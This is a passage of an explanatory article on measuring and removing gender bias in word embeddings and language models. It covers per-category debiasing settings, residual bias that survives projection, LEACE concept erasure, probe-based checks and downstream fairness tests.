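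Sugino and Itoh then debiased all the flagged words in the same way and compared the vectors before and after, using PCA plots and Google's Embedding Projector. The distance from "real name" to "father" grew slightly, from 0.997 to 1.007, and "mother" appeared as the seventh-nearest word to "real name". This improved the result for one word but didn't show the effect on the rest of the vocabulary. The vectors had also become shorter, and Sugino and Itoh acknowledged that they couldn't yet tell whether the lost information mattered.

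Sugino and Itoh wanted to set the strength of debiasing separately for groups of similar words. An automatic clustering method had suggested three groups in 2023, but no number of groups stood out on the 2025 data, so they switched to the five topics. The best argument for separate settings comes from a conference abstract, *可視化を用いた単語埋め込みのジェンダーバイアスとデバイアスの影響分析* (Sugino and Itoh, 2024), which reports that the categories with the most bias were not those most affected by debiasing. Removing all the bias does little harm in a category where bias is strong but debiasing has little effect on the words otherwise.

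### Does a word keep its topic?

To measure the damage, the program checks whether each word still belongs to the same topic after the change:

1. Change the word's vector, using the θ for its category.
2. Search the original table for the vector most similar to the changed one.
3. Pass the word that belongs to that vector to a classifier, which assigns it to one of the five categories.
4. Compare this category with the word's category before debiasing.

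The classifier is Google's language model BERT, which Sugino and Itoh trained further on Japanese news headlines and on labels they corrected by hand. BERT takes text as input rather than word2vec vectors, so the program has to convert each changed vector back into a word.

The toy embedding shows how a word can change topic. Full removal turns "nurse" into (0, 0.3, 0.866), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the original "nurse" but 0.95 with the original "engineer". The program would therefore pass "engineer" to BERT, and if BERT puts the two words in different categories, this counts as an error. Below a θ of about 0.89, the search still returns "nurse" and the score doesn't change.

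The share of correct categories measures how stable the words' meanings are, although Sugino and Itoh call it "model performance". Neither BERT nor any outside application uses the changed vectors. A program that sorts news articles might adapt to the new vectors during training and lose less accuracy than this test suggests. It might also lose more, because the test doesn't detect changes that keep a word within its topic, such as "minister" turning into "voter".

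Two of Sugino and Itoh's results are puzzling. They describe the categories before debiasing as the correct answers, so accuracy should start at 1, but they report 0.949. The loss from full removal, more than nine percentage points, also seems too large. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' English vectors, occupations had an average absolute cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction. Removing a component of that size leaves a cosine of 0.997 between the old vector and the new one, so the most similar original word should almost always be the word itself. On standard tests in the same study, Hard Debiasing only lowered a word-similarity score from 54.5 to 54.1 and left an analogy score at 57.0.

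The Japanese vectors may contain much larger gender components. Or the search may skip the word itself and return its closest neighbour, which would cause some errors even without debiasing. Sugino and Itoh don't say whether the search skips the word.

### Heatmaps and curves

The main display is a confusion matrix, a grid with the correct categories as rows and the predicted ones as columns. Each cell, coloured by value, gives the percentage of the row category's words that were classified in the column's category. For example, 0.9 per cent of business words were classified as sports before debiasing. The diagonal shows the percentage of words classified correctly. A second heatmap subtracts the grid before debiasing from the grid afterwards, which makes the damage from debiasing easy to see.

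After full bias removal, politics and science had lost the most words. Politics words often moved to entertainment, and science words to politics or entertainment. Sugino and Itoh suspect that entertainment words mostly stayed in their category because there are so many of them that a displaced word probably lands near another one. But business, the smallest category, also kept its words better than politics and science did, so size can't be the whole explanation.

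A line chart shows the trade-off between accuracy and bias for one category. It plots accuracy against θ, together with the bias of the category's most biased words, measured as the difference between their cosine similarities with a word for "man" and a word for "woman".

These charts are more useful for choosing a setting than a projected view of words, because they summarise thousands of words and the program computes them from the full vectors, so flattening can't distort them. However, they don't show individual words. A user can see that politics words moved to entertainment, but not whether "prime minister" was among them. A list of the words that changed category, next to the heatmap, would solve this. The heatmaps also contain no information about gender, so they can show damage to the categories but not whether gender bias was reduced.

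### Choosing a setting for politics

Sugino and Itoh varied θ for politics from 0 to 1 and kept the other four categories at 1. Accuracy hardly changed for θ between 0.1 and 0.7. No value gave both the highest accuracy and the lowest bias, so they looked for Pareto-optimal settings. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

For politics, these settings were 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. To see why the values from 0.1 to 0.5 are missing, suppose that settings of 0.3 and 0.6 both gave an accuracy of 0.87, with bias scores of 0.05 and 0.03. Nobody would have a reason to choose 0.3. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces both bias and accuracy, so the user has to decide whether the reduction in bias justifies the loss of accuracy. Because the accuracy curve is so flat, tiny differences may determine which values are included.

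Sugino and Itoh looked for a balanced setting in each category by adding accuracy and bias with equal weights. For politics, this gave a setting of 0.7.

| Category | θ to preserve meaning | Balanced θ | θ to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0 or 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8–1 |
| Science | 0.5–0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9–1 |
| Business | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8–1 |
| Sports | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Entertainment | 0.7–0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

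"Balanced" is less objective than it sounds, because accuracy and bias have different scales. With equal weights, a change of 0.01 in a cosine difference counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy. If the bias scores were twice as large for the same vectors, the balance would shift towards stronger debiasing. Sugino and Itoh don't mention putting the two measures on a common scale, so 0.7 isn't a reliable recommendation for other embeddings.

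### The accuracy gain and the bias left in

With the balanced settings, accuracy was 0.933, compared with 0.949 before debiasing and 0.855 after full removal. These settings thus avoided about 83 per cent of the loss caused by full removal, and every category did better.

Accuracy should be higher when less bias is removed. Setting θ to 0 everywhere would bring it back to 0.949 and leave all the bias in place. The gain in accuracy therefore means little without a bias score for the same vectors, and Sugino and Itoh don't report one for the final combination. They compare it with Hard Debiasing using only accuracy, a related score called F1 and a heatmap.

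Under the formula, words keep 30 per cent of their gender component in politics and business, 20 per cent in science, and 10 per cent in sports and entertainment. Politics words lost their topic most easily, so the formula removes the least from them, although stereotypes about political leaders may be among the more harmful ones. Separate settings can also create a new difference between topics. If "minister" and "coach" both start with a male component of 0.2, "minister" ends up with 0.06 and "coach" with 0.02.

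Within each category, the words also stay in the same order along the gender axis. Software that learns to magnify small differences could still use that order, even if the remaining components look small on a chart.

The study doesn't show that a separate setting for each category is better than a single milder one. Using a θ of 0.8 for every word might preserve as much meaning and leave a similar amount of bias. A fair test would compare the two approaches at the same level of remaining bias.

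### An interactive tool that does not exist yet

Sugino and Itoh produced their charts from separate runs. Although their title includes the word "interactively", they have not built an interface in which a user moves a slider and watches the charts change. Debiasing took too long for a practical response time, and faster algorithms made the results less accurate. They did not test the charts with outside users, so it is unknown whether people would choose better settings with them.

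The speed problem looks solvable. A word's new category depends only on its own θ, because the program always searches the original table. θ has 11 possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the program could process the vocabulary once for each value in advance and store the results. It could then look up the accuracy for any of the 161,051 combinations of settings across the five categories almost instantly.

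### Measuring both sides of the trade-off

Some information loss is unavoidable if the group is part of what the vectors represent. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures this loss in bits. Suppose a table has 1,024 equally likely words, half of them male and half female. Identifying a word takes 10 bits, one of which is its gender. Changed vectors can retain at best 9 bits without revealing gender. If they retain 9.5 bits, they must reveal at least half a bit about gender. The paper adds that fairness doesn't always require complete removal, which supports the idea of an adjustable setting. But bits don't distinguish a useful difference from a stereotype, so a user can't decide how much to remove from this calculation alone.

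Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, report both how much gender information is removed from English GloVe vectors and how well words' neighborhoods are preserved. Their method, LEOPARD, instead lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. It looks for the projection that makes male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words as hard to tell apart as possible. They compared it with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which change the vectors with neural networks. The table's first results column gives a neural network's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words. The second compares which half of all words are nearest to a given word before and after the change.

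| Method | Gender recovered (50% is chance) | Neighbours kept (0.50 is chance) | Agreement with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, 75 dimensions | 57.3% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| LEOPARD after a linear method, 125 dimensions | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The last version hides gender best and preserves the most meaning, a conclusion that accuracy alone could not support. One measure of meaning isn't enough, because the 75-dimension version keeps more neighbours than FaRM but matches human ratings much less closely.

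Saillenfest and Lemberger write that no number of dimensions is best for every purpose, and Kresin and colleagues concluded the same in 2026 about the number of gender directions to remove. The first direction accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation among their gender pairs and the first ten for more than 93 per cent, but removing each extra direction distorted the vectors further.

Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest two ways to choose a setting. A user can plot both measures for every setting and look for a point beyond which stronger removal brings little benefit. Or the user can set a limit on recoverable gender information and pick the mildest setting that meets it. The second approach would suit Sugino and Itoh's categories well, because the user decides how much bias to permit before looking at the accuracy.

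## Whether a neutral-looking view means the bias is gone

Removing the gender direction from the vector for "nurse" places the word exactly in the middle of the gender axis. A plot along that axis would therefore look neutral even if the rest of the vector still indicated which gender the word was originally associated with.

### Words that still cluster by gender

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender information in two debiased embeddings. One was Google's word2vec after Hard Debiasing. The other was a version of GloVe trained to confine gender to the last number of each vector, so that users could drop that number.

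Gonen and Goldberg labelled each word as male or female by its position between "he" and "she" in the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They then used a clustering program, without giving it the labels, to sort the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words into two groups. They also trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 labelled words and used it to predict the labels of 4,000 others. For professions, they counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours and compared the count with the profession's original lean.

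| Test | word2vec | After Hard Debiasing | GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right cluster (50% is chance) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Unseen words classified correctly (50% is chance) | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's lean and its male neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Debiasing changes how close a neutral word is to "he" and "she", but it hardly changes how close two neutral words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", yet it can still have "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" as neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg worry that software for screening job applications could learn to favour words from one group without using a pronoun.

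The first two tests probably overstate the problem. The most female-leaning words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier can separate many such words by topic, and an embedding that did not distinguish sport from childbirth would be less useful. The result for professions is more worrying, because a job's neighbours should not depend on whether men or women usually do it.

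Rathore and colleagues use VERB to show the same effect. In their plot after Hard Debiasing, "receptionist" and "homemaker" are still close, as are "lawyer" and "engineer". Someone who knows that homemakers are traditionally women could infer that receptionists are too. The plot makes the argument easy to grasp but is weak evidence by itself. Lawyers and engineers also share long training and professional status, so the two words might be close even if gender played no part.

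### A fourth number in the toy embedding

Adding a fourth number to each vector in the three-number toy embedding, to represent the kind of work, can show how this happens. The number is positive for technical jobs, negative for care and service jobs, and 0 for the pronouns, so "he" is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). With these two as seed words, Linear Projection sets the first number of every vector to zero. The last column of the table gives each word's position in VERB's gender view after this change, with the horizontal coordinate first.

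| Word | Original vector | After Linear Projection | In the gender view |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.3, 0.4, 0.866, 0.5) | (0, 0.4, 0.866, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) |
| mechanic | (0.4, 0.3, 0.866, 0.4) | (0, 0.3, 0.866, 0.4) | (0, 0.74) |
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.866, −0.5) | (0, 0.3, 0.866, −0.5) | (0, 0.75) |
| receptionist | (−0.3, 0.4, 0.866, −0.4) | (0, 0.4, 0.866, −0.4) | (0, 0.72) |

Each occupation now has the same cosine similarity with "he" as with "she". In the gender view, "engineer" appears almost on top of "receptionist", and "mechanic" almost on top of "nurse", so stereotypically male and female occupations look perfectly mixed.

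In the full space, however, "engineer" is 0.90 away from "receptionist" and only 0.14 away from "mechanic". A program that labels a word male if its fourth number is positive still labels all four occupations correctly. The view doesn't show this because its vertical axis is the direction of greatest remaining spread, which here is the difference between pronouns and occupations.

VERB's final step would reveal the problem in this small example. The new PCA view shows the two directions with the greatest spread, and the kind of work ranks second, so the technical jobs would appear on one side and the rest on the other. With more words on the plot, though, the kind of work could rank third and no longer be shown.

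### What linear erasure guarantees

Iterative Nullspace Projection removes such leftover information over many rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed how to do it in a single step. They proved that a linear classifier can't learn to separate two groups if and only if the groups have the same average vector.

In the proof, a linear classifier is trained by minimising a penalty for wrong predictions. With the usual penalties, its average penalty on a group is never lower than its penalty at the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, that single point has two conflicting labels, and the classifier can do no better than give every word the same answer.

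LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, the formula comes down to

x' = x − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Linear Projection with a two-means direction also subtracts a multiple of δ from each vector, but it ignores Σ and so usually changes the vectors more than necessary.

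Belrose and colleagues point out that removing the difference between two averages gives the same guarantee. A VERB user who chooses two-means therefore already has this guarantee, but only for the seed words. In the toy embedding, the seed words are just "he" and "she", so the guarantee doesn't cover "engineer" or "nurse".

Suppose the user instead enters "engineer, mechanic" and "nurse, receptionist" as the two groups. The difference between the averages is (0.7, 0, 0, 0.9), and removing it takes away most of the fourth number along with the first. "Engineer" ends up 0.08 from "receptionist" and 0.17 from "mechanic", so the two groups do mix. But software can no longer use the fourth number to tell technical jobs from care work.

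Even when two groups of words have equal averages, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries can still tell them apart. Suppose two male-leaning words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two female-leaning words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0). Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can do no better than give every word a 50 per cent chance of being male-leaning. But multiplying each word's two coordinates gives 1 for the male-leaning words and −1 for the female-leaning ones, and a small neural network can learn this rule. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated.

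*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that a further conflict arises when group and topic are related. Suppose 80 per cent of male-leaning jobs and 20 per cent of female-leaning jobs are technical, and the vectors contain a number that is 1 for technical jobs and 0 for others. The male average is 0.8 and the female average is 0.2. Deleting the number would remove this difference, but it would also remove the topic. Subtracting 0.6 from the number for every male-leaning job would make the averages equal, but male-leaning technical jobs would then be at 0.4 and female-leaning ones at 1, so anyone who looked only at technical jobs could tell the two groups apart.

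He and colleagues found this effect in image embeddings. They used LEACE to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment that is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an overall test did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. They didn't test word embeddings, but their proof applies to any vectors, and gender and occupation are related in the same way.

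### Do lower scores make software fairer?

Information that remains in the vectors does harm only if software uses it. Belrose and colleagues tested this with a program that used vectors from the language model BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies. For each profession, they compared how often the program correctly identified the men and the women who worked in it.

| Set-up | Correct professions | Gap between men and women |
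|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the predictor trained again | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE cut the gap by more than half, but retraining the predictor on the changed vectors erased about two thirds of that improvement. Developers normally train their software on the vectors they are given, so the gap after retraining, 0.158, is the more realistic figure.

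Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in finished software. They increased the bias in some embeddings and reduced it in others, then used them to train hundreds of models to either work out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution) or detect hate speech. WEAT was not a good predictor, because its scores did not reliably rise and fall with the bias in the finished software.

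In coreference resolution, bias measured in word2vec embeddings correlated moderately with bias in the system's results, but with fastText there was no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, the correlation depended on the method used to change the bias. Editing the finished vectors gave a positive correlation on one measure, while rebalancing the training text gave a negative one. Spanish hate speech detection showed no positive correlation overall.

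The choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. Before any debiasing, the hate speech programs with fastText vectors were 10 percentage points more precise for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while those with word2vec vectors were 4 points less precise. The study left out methods that remove a gender direction, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of Linear Projection.

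Katô and Miyao matched WEAT's word lists to the software test, but this helped only with coreference resolution. For hate speech, they still found little or no correlation. Even in coreference resolution, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 left a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation for a different bias measure vanished when the researchers computed the score on different sentences.

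Recent studies of large language models also seem to disagree. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected which occupation the models chose. The results with and without instructions in the prompt had a correlation of 0.94 or higher across 40 occupations.

This is strong evidence that instructions alone don't remove a stereotype. But it compares two measurements of the same behaviour on the same sentences, so it doesn't show that a score for the vectors would predict anything. The bias can also shrink while the correlation stays high. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, simple instructions reduced the average bias from 22 to 10 per cent.

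*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared how eight newer models associate surnames with status and how they score candidates. When forced to guess, seven of them linked upper-class Chilean surnames with prestigious schools and universities significantly more than they did common surnames. The gap reached 62 percentage points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. But when that model scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, the surname made practically no difference.

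Across the eight models, the link between the two measures was weak (0.20), but eight models are too few to rule out a stronger link. The candidates' files also contained clear evidence of merit, so a stereotype could have little influence.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing the bias, rather than only looking for correlations. They retrained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. They then trained the models to predict income, employment or credit risk. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons.

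Most of the improvements were small. In Llama, the gap between the two answers shrank by 89 per cent, but the difference in how often the model predicted a high income for men and women fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. On the credit data, one measure of unfairness in the same model almost doubled, from 0.130 to 0.240. So reducing a bias inside a model can improve the finished software, but the size of the reduction is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

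### What a picture can still do

These results make a neutral-looking plot weaker evidence that the bias is gone, but plots can still reveal suspicious patterns for the user to test. Gonen and Goldberg plotted their 1,000 words with t-SNE, before and after debiasing, to illustrate the clusters. In VERB's plot of occupations, the user can see that "receptionist" is still next to "homemaker", then check a list of neighbours in the full space to see whether the two words are really close.

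Scores can miss remaining bias just as plots can. In the four-number toy embedding, any score that compares an occupation's cosine with "he" and its cosine with "she" is zero after Linear Projection, but a plot of the third and fourth numbers would show the two groups. Finding the remaining bias depends on checking words and directions that the debiasing method didn't neutralise by design.

Pictures are probably most useful before the user modifies the embedding, when they can still replace a misplaced seed word, such as "queen" in the earlier VERB example. A score computed from a bad list doesn't show which word is the problem. Rathore and colleagues also suggest changing the seed words to see how stable the direction is. If the occupations swap sides when the user replaces "he" and "she" with first names, the user has reason to distrust both directions.

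### From word tables to language models

Rathore and colleagues write that the kind of debiasing in VERB can be extended to contextual embeddings, where a word's vector depends on the sentence. The obvious place to try this is a language model's token table, where the model first looks up a fixed vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in the text. The table has the same form as GloVe, so a tool like VERB could plot it and remove a gender direction from it.

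In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz and colleagues (2024) tried this without the plots, in a program that translates English into German, Hebrew and Russian. They checked whether the translations kept each person's gender in 1,584 sentences about people in jobs that are unusual for their gender, such as a female doctor.

Changing every token, as VERB changes every word, garbled the translations. Changing only professions that the table stores as a single token worked best. With the best choice of method and table, the share of correct genders rose from 57.7 to 61.9 per cent in German and from 45.6 to 48.4 per cent in Hebrew, but only from 41.0 to 41.2 per cent in Russian. One likely reason is that a profession split into several tokens has no single vector in the table, and only 59 per cent of the professions were single tokens in Russian, compared with 83 per cent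 in German.

The program has separate tables for reading English and producing the translation, and the result also depended on which one was debiased. Averaged over the three languages, the program got 48.1 per cent of genders right without debiasing. LEACE lowered this to 43.4 per cent when applied to the table for reading, but raised it to 53.8 per cent when applied to either of the tables for producing the translation. The 53.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the best results for the individual languages, which average only 50.5 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A plot of any one table would not show that the same change could help in one table and do harm in another.

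The token table is also only the starting point. In each layer, a language model updates the vector of every token with information from other tokens. In simplified form,

h'(i) = h(i) + Σ a(i, j) V h(j)

where h(i) is the vector of token i, V is a matrix that the model learned in training, and a(i, j) is a weight for how much token i takes from token j. In "He works as a nurse", the vector for "nurse" can take up gender from "he". This is useful, because a translation into German needs the male form of the word.

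The model then processes each vector separately, and this step can bring back a stereotype even without a pronoun. In the toy embedding, "nurse" enters the first layer as (0, 0.3, 0.866, −0.5) after Linear Projection. If the layer adds 0.8 times the fourth number to the first, the first number for "nurse" returns to its original −0.4. For "engineer" it becomes 0.4, more than the original 0.3, but a plot of the token table would still look neutral for both words.

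Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in turn, starting with the first because a change there alters the vectors that reach all later layers. They tested the method by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than gender. In the smallest LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions made no difference. The method clearly affects what a model does, but Belrose and colleagues say it still needs testing on narrower concepts.

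A version of VERB for language models would need to show the same word in many sentences and at many layers. Two thousand sentences and 32 layers would give 64,000 vectors for "nurse" alone, whereas GloVe has one.

### Tools that let a view guide the change

Most newer tools change a model's internal vectors while it runs and leave the token table alone. This is called steering, and in its simplest form it adds a multiple of a direction v to an internal vector h:

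h' = h + αv

Linear Projection is the special case where α = −(v · h), which leaves the result with no component along v. With other values of α, the user can strengthen a concept or push it past zero into its opposite.

*DimSteer* (2026) presents a writing tool in which a projection determines what the user can change. For a given prompt, the tool generates several texts, collects the model's internal vectors and runs PCA on them. The directions along which the vectors vary most become the user's controls. Unlike VERB, *DimSteer* doesn't require the user to name a concept first, which could help with biases that nobody has thought of. But it is meant for style, and a stereotype that makes little difference to the generated texts would probably vary too little to become a control.

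*VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes a tool for models that answer questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal vectors into many concepts. The user can view these concepts on a UMAP plot, see which are active, switch some off or strengthen them, and run the model again. VERB does not use UMAP because it bends straight directions. This distortion matters less in VisualScratchpad because the plot only helps the user find a concept, and the program makes the change in the full space.

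*ConceptViz* (2025) also combines exploring concepts with steering, but in language models. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents the Concept Explorer, which is designed for exploration rather than steering. It lets users browse a map of concepts at several levels of detail, much as the Embedding Projector does for words.

None of these tools was built mainly to reduce social bias, and there is little evidence on whether they help people make better changes. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) identifies only two studies that measured how such steering affects users. One of them, the evaluation of *ConceptViz*, focused on the interface and its general usability. The evidence for VERB has the same gap.

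### Checks to add to a picture

A user who wants to rely on a debiased embedding should choose the evaluation words before opening the tool, including new words for the groups as well as new occupations. Gonen and Goldberg used first names instead of words such as "girl" and "her", which Hard Debiasing handles well. In both debiased embeddings, male and female names still had significantly different associations with career and family, mathematics and art, and science and art.

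The next check is a classifier probe, a small program trained to predict words' original lean from their new vectors. It has to be tested on words it wasn't trained on, because success on the training words proves nothing. Failure on the words used for debiasing is also uninformative. As He and colleagues note, a linear probe scores at chance on the data used to fit LEACE because LEACE was designed to produce that result.

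It is best to run both a linear and a nonlinear probe, and to run them on the original vectors as well for comparison. The test list should be long, because with only 20 words, guessing gets 14 or more right about 6 per cent of the time. If there are enough words, the user can repeat the probes within one topic, such as technical jobs, to see whether they can still recover gender when the topic gives no clue.

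A probe could also fail because the change destroyed useful information. The user should therefore run a word-similarity test too, as DebIE does, and can add Sugino and Itoh's category test as a rough check.

The most important check is to test the new table on the task it will be used for. For software that sorts job applications, the user would train one version with the old table and one with the new, then give both versions pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The versions need separate training because much of the bias can return when a program learns from the changed vectors, as the biography experiment showed. The user should also compare how often each version rejects qualified men and qualified women in real applications, since invented pairs may leave out the hobbies, schools and career breaks that reveal gender in practice.
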